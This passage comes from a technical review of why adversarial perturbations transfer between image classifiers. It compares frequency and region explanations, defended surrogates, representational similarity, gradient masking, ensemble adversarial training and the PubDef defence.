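Smooth perturbations had no advantage on CIFAR-10, where the images are 32 pixels a side. Sharma and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained network with a perturbation budget of 8 and removed more and more of the high frequencies from the perturbations. The white-box success rate fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 26.5% with only the lowest 4 by 4 frequencies. The transfer success rate fell from 38.1% to 20.0% when the perturbations came from another adversarially trained network, and from 14.4% to 14.0% when they came from a standard network.

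They attribute this to the small size of the images, which limits the range of frequencies. But the defence also changed, from ensemble adversarial training to training against PGD, and either difference could explain the result. The last series of figures is also hard to interpret as evidence about frequency. The network misclassified 12.9% of clean test images, so if the success rate counts every wrong label, the standard surrogate's perturbations had almost no effect at any frequency.

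Some of Liang and colleagues' results suggest that image size is not the whole explanation. They attacked two ensemble-defended CIFAR-10 networks from three different surrogates, giving six comparisons. The translation-invariant attack did better than diverse inputs in four of them, by 2 to 3 points, but never did better on the two undefended networks. The effect is small but resembles the one on larger images.

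### Why success rates fit both explanations

Both explanations predict that blurring the perturbation raises its success rate on defended targets. If region is the cause, blurring helps because the perturbation then depends less on the surrogate's exact region. If frequency is the cause, it helps because the blurred perturbation contains more of the smooth patterns that the defended network still responds to.

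The details of the attack don't show which explanation is right either. Dong and colleagues expected the uniform kernel to do worse because it gives too much weight to large shifts, which makes the perturbation less effective on the unshifted image. But a 15 by 15 pixel uniform kernel is also a poor low-pass filter. It keeps 7% of the strength of stripes 2 pixels apart, more than either Gaussian does, and only 7% of the strength of stripes 16 pixels apart, which the Gaussians preserve much better. The levelling-off at a kernel size of 15 could mean that larger shifts add nothing, or that the blur has already removed the fine detail that matters.

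The shifts are too small to make the region explanation very plausible, at least for regions of the size that class activation maps show. A shift of 7 pixels is about a fifth of a cell in Inception v3's final grid. Blurring a gradient over that distance cannot move it from a dog's head to its legs, and the Gaussian weighting gives most of the weight to even smaller shifts.

A short blur can still help in distant regions, because a sign attack changes pixels by the full budget even where the surrogate's gradient is weak and mostly noise. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the 15 by 15 Gaussian reduces it by a factor of 8 to 13, depending on the Gaussian's width. Where the two networks share a smooth signal only a fifth as strong as the noise, blurring with the narrower Gaussian raises the share of pixels at which the surrogate's signs match the signal from 58% to about 95%.

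The blur could make the perturbation effective in areas that the defended network uses but the surrogate hardly does. The weak single-step gains under a Euclidean limit fit this explanation, because an attack with that limit barely changes pixels where the gradient is weak. But this explanation still depends on frequency, because blurring recovers the shared signal only if that signal is smooth.

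The blur produced the smallest gain for JPEG compression in both columns of the table. This fits poorly with a simple frequency explanation, because JPEG removes fine perturbations more reliably than smooth ones. Much of the fine perturbation may survive anyway at a budget of 16, which allows changes larger than JPEG's rounding steps.

### An experiment that could separate them

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the perturbation's location and spatial frequency one at a time. This requires two areas of equal size in each photograph, one that mainly affects the standard surrogate's prediction and one that mainly affects the defended target's. Adding noise to different parts of the photograph would identify these areas more reliably than Grad-CAM, which can miss real differences.

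The attacker would then compute four perturbations on the surrogate, each limited to one of the two areas and to either smooth or fine patterns. All four would have the same budget and the same average change per pixel. The table shows invented success rates, in percent, for the two extreme cases.

| Perturbation | If only region matters | If only frequency matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, in the surrogate's area | 5 | 5 |
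| Smooth, in the surrogate's area | 5 | 20 |
| Fine, in the target's area | 20 | 5 |
| Smooth, in the target's area | 20 | 20 |

Real results would probably fall between the two columns, and the sizes of the two effects would show how much region and spatial frequency each contribute. If smooth perturbations helped only in the target's area, transfer would depend on the combination of the two.

The experiment would also need to repeat the four attacks with the target's own gradients, to show how much damage is possible in each area and frequency band. Otherwise, a failure to transfer could be mistaken for robustness. Testing a standard target would show whether the results are specific to defended classifiers. The perturbation would have to fade gradually at the edges of each area, because a sharp edge adds high-frequency detail. Region and frequency cannot be fully separated, since a pattern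 that repeats every 64 pixels does not fit into an area much smaller than that.

Published experiments include parts of this design. Sharma and colleagues varied the perturbation's frequency but did not control where in the picture it was strongest. Zou and colleagues' attack adds gradients from areas outside those important to the surrogate, which changes the perturbation's location but does not control its frequency.

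### What remains on current robust models

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues found that the translation-invariant attack was at best slightly ahead of similar attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It came just behind LGV at a budget of 4 and just ahead at 16, where its lead is 2.5 percentage points in one of the paper's tables and less than half a point in another.

The translation-invariant attack's advantage over the momentum attack has held up fairly well as a ratio of success rates. The translation-invariant attack succeeds about 1.7 times as often on this network at a budget of 4, and about twice as often on the defended Swin-L. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding the blur to the momentum attack multiplied its success rate by 1.7 to 2.7 on the three ensemble adversarially trained networks. The newer ratios are rougher because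 Djilani and colleagues didn't include a matched pair of attacks with and without the blur.

Even after doubling, the success rate against the defended networks is still very low. At a budget of 16, the translation-invariant attack still fools the standard ResNet-50 more than four times as often as the defended one, and about twelve times as often as the defended Swin-L. If the defended networks resisted transfer only because standard surrogates produce perturbations with too much fine detail, removing that detail should have closed most of the gap, as it did for the ensemble adversarially trained network in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

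This also makes image size a less likely explanation for the CIFAR-10 result. The ImageNet photographs are large enough to contain low-frequency perturbations, yet smoothing the perturbation gains only a few points on strongly defended networks. Ensemble adversarial training uses mostly fine-grained perturbations from standard networks, so it may leave the defended network vulnerable to smooth ones. PGD training attacks the network being trained, so it can find and correct a weakness to smooth perturbations.

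## Do attacks made on defended networks transfer better?

Attacks computed on defended networks transfer much better to other defended networks than attacks computed on standard networks do. Against standard targets, attacks computed on slightly robust networks transfer better than those computed on standard networks, but attacks computed on very robust networks do much worse.

If defended classifiers differ from standard ones but resemble each other, attacks made on defended surrogates should transfer better to defended targets than attacks made on standard surrogates. An explanation based only on the target's robustness doesn't predict this, because a robust target should resist perturbations from any surrogate. The CIFAR-10 results in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* already fitted the prediction. But confirming it doesn't show whether defended networks resemble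 each other in the regions they use, their features or the spatial frequencies they respond to.

### The same architectures, trained both ways

Awad and colleagues assembled standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 ImageNet architectures. They used a low-compute form of adversarial training that processes each batch of images four times in a row and updates both the weights and the perturbation on every pass. The perturbation budget during training was 2.

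The surrogates were four small networks, DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and the transformer ViT-Tiny, each in both versions. The sixteen targets were eight larger architectures, also in both versions. The attack used momentum and followed integrated gradients instead of the plain gradient. It was run on 2,000 validation photographs with a budget of 16. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The averages for clean images come from the study's results for each target.

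| Targets | Clean images | Attacked from standard surrogates | Attacked from defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.28 | 32.88 | 26.58 |
| Defended | 64.32 | 48.09 | 13.16 |

Attacks made on standard surrogates removed a quarter of the defended targets' clean accuracy, while attacks made on defended surrogates removed four fifths. Attacking the defended version of a surrogate did more damage than attacking the standard version in all 32 pairs of surrogate and target architecture when the target was defended, and in 27 when it was standard. Three of the five exceptions paired a surrogate with a larger network from its own family, such as DenseNet121 with DenseNet201.

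Awad and colleagues also conclude that attacks made on defended surrogates harm defended targets even more than standard targets. That depends on whether harm is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy. The attacks lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target by about 51 percentage points, but the defended targets started with lower accuracy, so they lost a larger share of it.

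The attack budget of 16 is eight times the training budget, so the defended targets have almost no robustness at that strength. A white-box PGD attack with a budget of only 5 reduces their accuracy to between 6% and 13%. So when a perturbation at the full attack budget fails on one of these networks, the cause is nearly always misdirection.

The white-box results show how much of their budget the transferred attacks waste. On average, white-box PGD leaves these eight targets with 51% accuracy at a budget of 1, 16% at a budget of 4 and 10% at a budget of 5. A perturbation of 16 made on a standard surrogate therefore does about as much damage as a white-box perturbation of slightly more than 1, while one made on a defended surrogate does as much as a white-box perturbation of between 4 and 5.

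Awad and colleagues trained the defended networks themselves but used pretrained weights from TensorFlow's collection for the standard ones. This weakens the design because all the defended convolutional networks had the same training recipe, which could have made them more alike for reasons unrelated to adversarial training.

### A more robust surrogate and a smaller budget

*RobustBlack* avoids that problem because its defended surrogate and its defended targets come from different research teams. Djilani and colleagues ran their attacks from two versions of WideResNet-101-2, a standard one and a strong defended one from RobustBench, with a budget of 4. Each table cell gives the success rates in percent, first from the standard surrogate and then from the defended one.

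| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-18 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 51.6 → 16.0 | 1.0 → 12.4 | 0.5 → 8.9 |
| Diverse inputs | 66.0 → 15.3 | 1.5 → 13.8 | 0.9 → 8.7 |
| Translation-invariant | 41.5 → 8.5 | 2.0 → 12.4 | 1.2 → 6.8 |
| Ghost networks | 49.4 → 18.0 | 1.1 → 14.2 | 0.5 → 8.2 |
| LGV | 87.4 → 81.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 1.1 → 1.6 |

Across all eleven attacks, including two that also query the target, using defended surrogates raised the success rate on four defended targets by about 6.5 percentage points on average, but lowered it on the standard ResNet-50 by about 35 points. On Swin-L, the momentum attack had the largest relative gain, with its success rate rising from 0.51% to 8.94%.

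A success rate of 8% or 9% should be compared with AutoAttack's, which is only 26% on Swin-L. The momentum attack succeeds on about 2% as many images as AutoAttack when it uses the standard surrogate, and on 34% as many when it uses the defended one. With the standard surrogate, the attack succeeds a hundred times as often on the standard ResNet-50 as on Swin-L. The ratio falls to about six if the attack on Swin-L uses the defended surrogate, and a factor of nearly four in that ratio is explained by how few of Swin-L's predictions even AutoAttack can change.

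LGV barely gained on the defended targets because its extra training destroyed the surrogate's robustness. Djilani and colleagues found that ten of the resulting networks had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ten Ghost versions of the same surrogate averaged 51.5%. The LGV networks began with a defended network's weights and architecture, yet their perturbations, like those from a standard surrogate, succeeded often on the standard target and rarely on the defended ones. The advantage on defended targets therefore seems to depend on whether the surrogate is robust at the time of the attack, not on its design or history.

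The momentum attack also transferred better to the ensemble of a defended and a standard network when it was made on the defended surrogate. With the standard surrogate, it fooled the ensemble on 2.0% of images, about four times as often as it fooled Swin-L. With the defended surrogate, it fooled the ensemble on 7.6%, less often than it fooled Swin-L. This supports the earlier suspicion that the ensemble's standard network made it vulnerable to perturbations from standard surrogates.

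Blurring the gradient, as the translation-invariant attack does, also stopped helping when the surrogate was defended. From the standard surrogate, this attack did better than the momentum and diverse-inputs attacks on both defended targets in the table. From the defended surrogate, it did worse than both on Swin-L and had no advantage on ResNet-18. A defended network's gradient probably contains little fine texture, so blurring it mostly removes useful detail. This fits the frequency explanation of why the blur helps with standard surrogates.

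### Why the two studies disagree about standard targets

On standard targets, defended surrogates did slightly better than standard ones in one study and far worse in the other. The most likely reason is that the defended surrogates differed in robustness. The four used by Awad and colleagues keep only 7% to 14% accuracy under white-box PGD at a budget of 4. The Ghost versions of the surrogate in *RobustBlack* keep about half under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

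Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, varied the surrogate's robustness directly, using a series of ResNet-50 networks, each trained against perturbations of a different maximum Euclidean length, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At a length of 0.1, a training perturbation spread evenly over the image would change each value by only about 0.07 on the scale of 0 to 255.

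The attacks were targeted, which makes transfer harder. They ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16 and combined momentum, diverse inputs and the translation-invariant blur. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images to which standard target networks assigned the attacker's chosen label. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

| Surrogate's training length | Average of eight convolutional targets | Vision transformer | CLIP |
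|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Attacks on standard convolutional networks succeeded most often when the surrogate was trained on perturbations of length about 0.1, and less often at greater lengths. Perturbations from the standard surrogate did not transfer to five defended targets trained at length 3, but success on these targets rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. An attacker should therefore use a slightly robust surrogate against standard networks and a more robust one against defended networks.

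Springer and colleagues then tested how well the features themselves transfer between networks. They perturbed one photograph until the surrogate's late-layer activations resembled those for a second, unrelated photograph. They gave the perturbed photograph and the second one to another network and computed the cosine similarity between its activations for the two. If both networks respond to the same patterns, this similarity should be high.

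For the standard network Xception, this similarity was 0.46 with a standard surrogate. With surrogates trained at a length of 0.1 it was 0.59, and it fell to 0.45 at a length of 3 and 0.40 at 5. Surrogates trained at a length of 3 still did better than the standard one on eight of twelve networks, but those trained at a length of 5 did better on only five networks.

This allows a rough comparison with the other two studies. A change of 2 in every pixel value has a Euclidean length of about 3, so the surrogates of Awad and colleagues should be no more robust than the ones trained at 3, where the advantage has shrunk but not quite disappeared. The surrogate in *RobustBlack* is much more robust and would fall beyond that point. The comparison is rough because similar activations don't guarantee a successful attack and the two kinds of training limit differ in more than size.

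Springer and colleagues suggest that slightly robust networks use features that overlap with those of every standard network they tested, while very robust networks ignore many of the features that standard networks need. A small model shows how this can make transfer peak on standard targets but rise steadily on defended ones as the source network becomes more robust. Suppose each gradient is a weighted sum of perpendicular patterns of equal length. All networks share an outline, standard networks also share a texture, and each standard network has a pattern that no other network uses. The standard target has weights of 1 on the outline, 2 on the texture and 2 on its own pattern. The defended target uses only the outline.

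| Surrogate | Weights on outline, texture and private pattern | Share of white-box maximum, standard target | Share of white-box maximum, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 2, 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Slightly robust | 1, 1, 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Very robust | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The shares are the cosines between the gradients, so they apply to a perturbation of limited Euclidean length. The model assumes that adversarial training removes the private pattern before the shared texture. Under that assumption, slight robustness in the surrogate helps transfer because less of the perturbation goes into patterns that only the surrogate uses, but further robustness hurts transfer to standard targets because the perturbation no longer contains the texture they rely on most.

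Another possible explanation is smoothness. Djilani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, as confirming that when a surrogate is trained on mildly perturbed images, its smoothness and its gradient alignment with the target both affect transfer. Removing private patterns would tend to improve both, so this explanation is hard to distinguish from the one based on private patterns.

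The attack budget may also account for part of the disagreement. A small change can reverse the texture that a standard target relies on, but it takes a larger one to alter an outline enough to affect the classification. Perturbations from a defended surrogate should therefore gain more on standard targets when the budget rises from 4 to 16. This is a guess, because neither study tested its defended surrogates at both budgets, and the attacks also differed.

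### How alike are defended networks inside?

Several studies have compared networks' representations (their late activations) without attacking the networks. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) examined which changes to a CIFAR-10 image leave a network's activations the same. Two ResNets and two VGG networks, each trained with two random seeds, shared more of these invariances after adversarial training, even across architectures. A standard network and an adversarially trained one shared fewer. The prediction about transfer assumes this pattern, but the study used small images and few architectures.

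For ImageNet networks, a common measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $R$ and $R'$ contain two networks' activations for the same images, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^\top R\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F \, \|R'^\top R'\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. If each network has a single neuron, it is the squared correlation between the two neurons' responses.

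Ordinary photographs can make CKA misleadingly high. Suppose one network has a neuron that detects dog fur and another has one that detects dog ears. On two photographs of dogs and two of ships, both neurons respond with 1, 1, 0, 0, so the CKA between them is 1 even though they detect different things.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, dealt with this by inverting images, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They took an unrelated starting picture and adjusted it to match one network's activations for the original photograph, which adds only the features that this network uses. In the example, inversion through the first network would add fur but no ears. If the first and third starting pictures happened to contain ears, the second neuron would respond with 1, 0, 1, 0, and CKA would fall to 0.

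On ordinary images, nine ImageNet architectures had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.67, according to *a better index of similarity*, Jones's summary of the work. On inverted images, the similarity was much lower but rose as the networks became more robust. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards one universal set of representations, whatever their architecture.

They also found that the overlap between robust and standard networks is asymmetric. A natural reading is that standard networks respond to most of the features robust networks use, while robust networks do not respond to many of the features standard networks use. That would match the transfer results of Awad and colleagues, where attacks made on defended surrogates harmed standard targets, but attacks made on standard surrogates had little effect on defended ones.

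Later results support the universality claim only in part. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. For inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. For ordinary images, it rose clearly on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet only one of the four measures rose significantly.

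The networks' predictions on ordinary images also agreed less often as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced this to the final layer, which turns the late activations into class scores. When they replaced that layer in the most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one, most pairs of these networks agreed more often than pairs of standard networks did, but the networks lost some accuracy and robustness.

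A perturbation can transfer between two networks even if their final layers disagree. If it changes their late activations in much the same way, it can cause both to misclassify the image, though perhaps with different wrong labels. This suggests that defended surrogates should have a larger advantage in untargeted attacks than in targeted ones, which require both networks to output the same wrong label.

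### Shared regions or shared features?

These measurements favour the explanation that robust networks use the same features over the explanation that they use the same regions of the image. They compare how networks respond to patterns in the image, and robust networks are most consistently similar on inverted images, which were built to isolate the features a network uses. The measurements don't rule out shared regions, because two networks that respond to the same patterns will usually respond to them in the same places.

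Awad and colleagues attribute the strong transfer between defended networks to shared regions as well as shared features. Their evidence is the small set of integrated-gradient maps that also showed the ostrich, but they did not measure how much the maps from different defended architectures overlap.

The region explanation accounts less well for why defended surrogates did better than standard ones on defended targets. Nourelahi and colleagues found that class activation maps from standard and defended versions of the same architecture look much alike. If using the same region were enough for transfer, the standard surrogates should have done nearly as well as the defended ones. This argument isn't decisive, because the maps can miss real differences.

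Attacks made on defended networks also transfer better from convolutional networks to transformers. Attacks made on the three standard convolutional surrogates left the defended transformer ViT-Base with an average accuracy of 55%, while attacks made on their defended versions left it with 19%. Zou and colleagues' masking test suggested that standard transformers use different image regions from convolutional networks. If that difference persists after adversarial training, it did not prevent transfer from the defended convolutional surrogates. It may have weakened it, since attacks made on the defended transformer ViT-Tiny reduced ViT-Base's accuracy to 7%.

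Klabunde and colleagues print one inverted image that bears more directly on image regions. When they inverted a photograph of a fish through two robust networks, the procedure added the fins and skin texture but not the dark background. The noise tests of Moayeri and colleagues would suggest the reverse, but this is a single picture. A proper test would add noise to one area at a time in many photographs and check whether two defended networks lose accuracy in the same areas more often than a defended and a standard network do.

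## Does resistance to transferred attacks mean a classifier is robust?

No. A classifier can resist most perturbations computed on other networks and still get every image wrong when the attacker uses its own gradients. Early papers on defences often treated these as one property, but they are easy to separate. Suppose an attacker has a list of transfer attacks, and attack $i$ adds the perturbation $\delta_i(x)$ to image $x$. For a classifier $f$, the two accuracies are

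$$A_{\mathrm{transfer}} = \min_i \Pr\big[f(x+\delta_i(x)) = y\big], \qquad A_{\mathrm{worst}} = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\big]$$

Accuracy on transferred attacks, $A_{\mathrm{transfer}}$, depends on a finite list of perturbations, while worst-case accuracy, $A_{\mathrm{worst}}$, depends on every perturbation within the budget. If the listed perturbations are all within the budget, $A_{\mathrm{worst}}$ can't exceed $A_{\mathrm{transfer}}$, but it can be far lower.

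### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained against a single-step attack. This attack resembles the fast gradient sign method, but it moves the image towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The network resisted single-step attacks computed from its own gradients, and Kurakin and colleagues had concluded that it should also resist transferred attacks.

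But single-step training can also lower its loss by weakening the attack instead of making the network robust. The loss at $x^{adv}_1$, the image that the attack reaches in its single step, is then far below the worst loss within the budget:

$$J(x^{adv}_1, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y)$$

A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose changing the pixel by $\delta$ changes the loss by $0.5\delta - 0.2\sin(5\delta)$. The loss rises overall as $\delta$ increases, but the sine term makes the slope $-0.5$ at $\delta = 0$. An attacker who can change the pixel by up to 4 therefore steps to $\delta = -4$, which lowers the loss by 1.8, although $\delta = +4$ would have raised it by 1.8. A surrogate without the sine term has a positive slope at $\delta = 0$, so its perturbation does more damage than one computed from the network's own gradient. The network's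 own slope is also positive if the attacker moves the pixel by 0.5 in either direction before computing the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this on 1,000 test images. On a standard Inception v3, a single-step attack reached 19% of the loss an iterative attack reached, but on the adversarially trained version it reached only 7%. The cosine similarity between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradient was longer on average (0.17 against 0.10), so a very flat loss doesn't explain why the single step was weak. Nor does this network's resistance come from the small gradient at the clean image that the first-order account of adversarial training would suggest.

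The table gives error rates in percent at a budget of 16. In the last column, the attacker uses half the budget for a random step and the rest for one gradient step.

| Target | Clean images | Own gradient | Transferred from a standard Inception v4 | Own gradient after a random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0 | 69.6 | 43.8 | 80.0 |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0 | 26.6 | 36.3 | 64.8 |
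| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 56.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 19.8 | 21.4 | 31.0 | 37.5 |

On both adversarially trained networks, a perturbation computed on another network did more damage than one computed from the network's own gradient. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random step followed by a gradient step even did more damage than two gradient steps (64.8% against 58.3%), so a random first step was better than one along the gradient. The random first step was not better on Inception ResNet v2.

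The adversarially trained networks also made poor surrogates. Perturbations from the adversarially trained Inception v3 produced a 36.4% error rate on the standard Inception v3, compared with 43.8% for perturbations from Inception v4. If training had only taught the network to resist a particular kind of perturbation, those perturbations should still have worked on other networks.

Single-step training can avoid masking. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) attributes masking to overfitting on single-step perturbations and reports that models trained with its variant also withstand multi-step attacks. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes three extra training penalties to reduce masking.

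### Training on other networks' perturbations

Ensemble adversarial training removes the incentive to mask the gradient by taking some of the perturbations from fixed networks. Tramèr and colleagues replaced half the images in each training batch with attacked ones. The perturbations came sometimes from the network in training and sometimes from one of two or three pre-trained networks. (The usual names of these models count the network in training as well, so the Inception v3 "trained with three networks" had two fixed ones.)

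They tested the results with 20 transfer attacks computed on networks that were not used in training. The table gives the error rate, in percent, under the strongest attack.

| Architecture | Standard | Single-step training | Ensemble training, two fixed networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 51.2 | 40.8 | 34.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 44.4 | 34.5 | 27.0 |

The clean error rates range from 19.6% to 23.6%, so the strongest attack added only about 7 points of error to the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2.

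Adding a third fixed network to the training of Inception v3 lowered the transfer error by 0.6 points, to 33.4%, but raised the error under a single-step white-box attack from 30.0% to 43.3%. With more fixed networks, Inception v3 trained on fewer perturbations from its own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from generating perturbations separately from the network being trained, and that varying them helps only marginally.

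Stronger white-box attacks, which added a random step or took several gradient steps, still produced error rates similar to those of the networks with single-step training, about 60% for Inception v3. Ensemble training did reduce gradient masking. A single step now reached 13% to 18% of the iterative attack's loss on the two Inception v3 models, and two gradient steps were again more effective than the random step. Ensemble training also improved resistance to transferred attacks, but it did not make the network robust.

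The transfer results also reflected the attacks available in 2017. The strongest of the 20 attacks were single-step, because the iterative ones transferred poorly. Two years later, Dong and colleagues' translation-invariant attack, combined with diverse inputs and four surrogates, fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 78% of images.

Averages over many attacks can also hide a weakness. The winner of the 2017 defence competition averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks but fell to 11.8% on some of them. The best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came from an entry that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained network.

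Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and later white-box evaluations found that many other defences of the period had seemed to resist transferred perturbations but were weak against an attacker who knew how they worked.

### An ensemble that ranks high and transfers badly

A classifier can also do well against white-box attacks and comparatively badly against transferred ones. The ensemble of a defended and a standard network in *RobustBlack* comes from *MixedNUTS* (2024), which combines existing networks without retraining them. MixedNUTS transforms the class scores before mixing them, which changes how confident a network is but hardly affects its accuracy. The ensemble is 81.5% accurate on clean images and 58.5% accurate under AutoAttack, second only to Swin-L among the models that Djilani and colleagues tested.

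Even so, at a budget of 4, attacks from standard surrogates were often more successful against the ensemble than against the three plain residual networks. BASES, for example, changed 4.8% of the ensemble's predictions but at most 2.8% of any residual network's. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's standard network is the cause, and a small example shows how it could be.

Suppose the ensemble averages the two networks' probabilities, weighting the standard network 0.4 and the defended one 0.6. A transferred perturbation fools the standard network completely and leaves the defended network's output unchanged.

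| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network: correct label, wrong label | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.99 |
| Defended network: correct label, wrong label | 0.95, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.20 |
| Ensemble: correct label, wrong label | 0.57, 0.41 | 0.30, 0.52 |

The ensemble classifies image A correctly because the defended network is confident enough to outweigh the standard one. It misclassifies image B, which the defended network alone would have classified correctly. A white-box attack could probably have fooled the defended network on image B too, because the correct class led by only a small margin. The standard network's weakness can therefore raise the success rate of transferred attacks without much raising that of white-box attacks.

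With defended surrogates, the ensemble resisted eight of the eleven attacks, including the momentum attack, better than both Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. The exceptions were the universal perturbation, which hardly worked on any model, and LGV and TREMBA, which still fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 81% and 68% of images. So the ensemble did worse when the attack could still fool a standard network, as the hypothesis predicts.

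Djilani and colleagues' tables only partly support their claim that the trends stay the same at larger budgets. At a budget of 16, the ensemble resists every attack from standard surrogates better than the three residual networks do. It remains weaker than Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which have about the same accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Training only against public networks

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave up white-box robustness. They assumed that the defender keeps the network's parameters secret and blocks repeated queries by other means, and that the attacker can compute perturbations on downloaded public networks but can't train a new surrogate. With $s$ public networks and $a$ known attack methods, the attacker has only $s \cdot a$ options.

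They describe this as a game. In the simple version, the defender trains four networks, each against PGD perturbations from a different public network, and chooses among them at random. If both sides play optimally, the defender's accuracy is 73.0%. A single network trained on all four kinds of perturbation does much better, with over 90% accuracy against each. Its training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_i \pi_i \, J\big(f_\theta(x + \delta_i(x)), y\big)\Big]$$

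where $\pi_i$ is the weight on attack $i$. None of the perturbations depend on the parameters $\theta$. This takes ensemble adversarial training a step further, since the network never trains on perturbations from its own gradient.

Training on every public network would take a lot of computation, so Sitawarin and colleagues choose one of each broad type. For ImageNet, they use a standard network, an adversarially trained one, and one trained to tolerate corruptions such as noise. For CIFAR-10, they add a network adversarially trained with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. They test against 264 attacks, which pair each of 24 public networks with each of 11 attack methods. The table gives accuracy in percent.

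| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, strongest transfer attack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

The ImageNet comparison probably overstates PubDef's advantage. The adversarially trained network is a ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues, and the 24 surrogates include a ResNet-50 by the same team. If they are the same network, the strongest "transfer" attack on it was a white-box attack. The adversarially trained network's accuracy of 36.2% is close to the 35% that RobustBench lists for that ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is not among the surrogates, so PubDef's 20-point advantage on CIFAR-10 is better evidence.

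A white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Since PGD uses the network's own gradients, this also shows that they are not masked. Transferred attacks fail because the network has learned to classify correctly the perturbations that the surrogates' gradients produce, but it still misclassifies images with other perturbations within the budget. An attacker can find some of these perturbations without gradients. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack with 1,000 queries per image reduced PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to the inputs, an existing defence against queries, raised PubDef's accuracy under that attack to 79.8% but lowered its clean accuracy to 88.9%.

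The resistance extends beyond the attacks used in training. On ImageNet, PubDef's accuracy was 70.6% against the attacks it trained on and 63.0% against the strongest of all 264. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the space allowed by the perturbation budget. For any one image, 264 perturbations span at most 264 dimensions, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. However, perturbations from different standard networks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.23 for those from adversarially trained networks. The evidence for a shared subspace is therefore stronger for perturbations from adversarially trained networks.

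PubDef still depends heavily on the types of surrogate used in its training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 88.6% to 56.9% when Sitawarin and colleagues left out the corruption-trained network, and to 60.1% when they instead left out the network trained with a length limit. In every test, the strongest attack came from the missing type. The researchers also acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and perhaps bypass the defence.

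### What a failed transfer attack shows

A classifier can resist transferred attacks without being robust, because a different perturbation of the same image may still fool it. For PubDef on ImageNet, accuracy under transfer attack overstates robustness by 63 percentage points. A transferred perturbation that succeeds does prove that the classifier isn't robust on that image.

A white-box attack with the same budget can show whether a classifier resists transferred attacks because it is robust or because those attacks were misdirected, unless the classifier's gradients are masked. Masking is the likely reason for a failed white-box attack if that attack lowers accuracy less than one transferred from another network, or less than a gradient-free search such as Square.

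Djilani and colleagues suggest that white-box robustness could serve as a proxy for resistance to transfer, but their results don't support inferring white-box robustness from resistance to transfer. All nine of their defended models came from RobustBench's white-box ranking, where a network like PubDef could not have appeared near the top.

The same caution applies to the attention maps used to argue that defended classifiers rely on different regions of an image. Dong and colleagues' 2019 figure included maps from networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which improves resistance to transferred attacks but leaves a network weak against white-box attacks. An unusual map from such a network might help explain why transferred perturbations fail against it, but is not evidence that robust networks rely on different regions.
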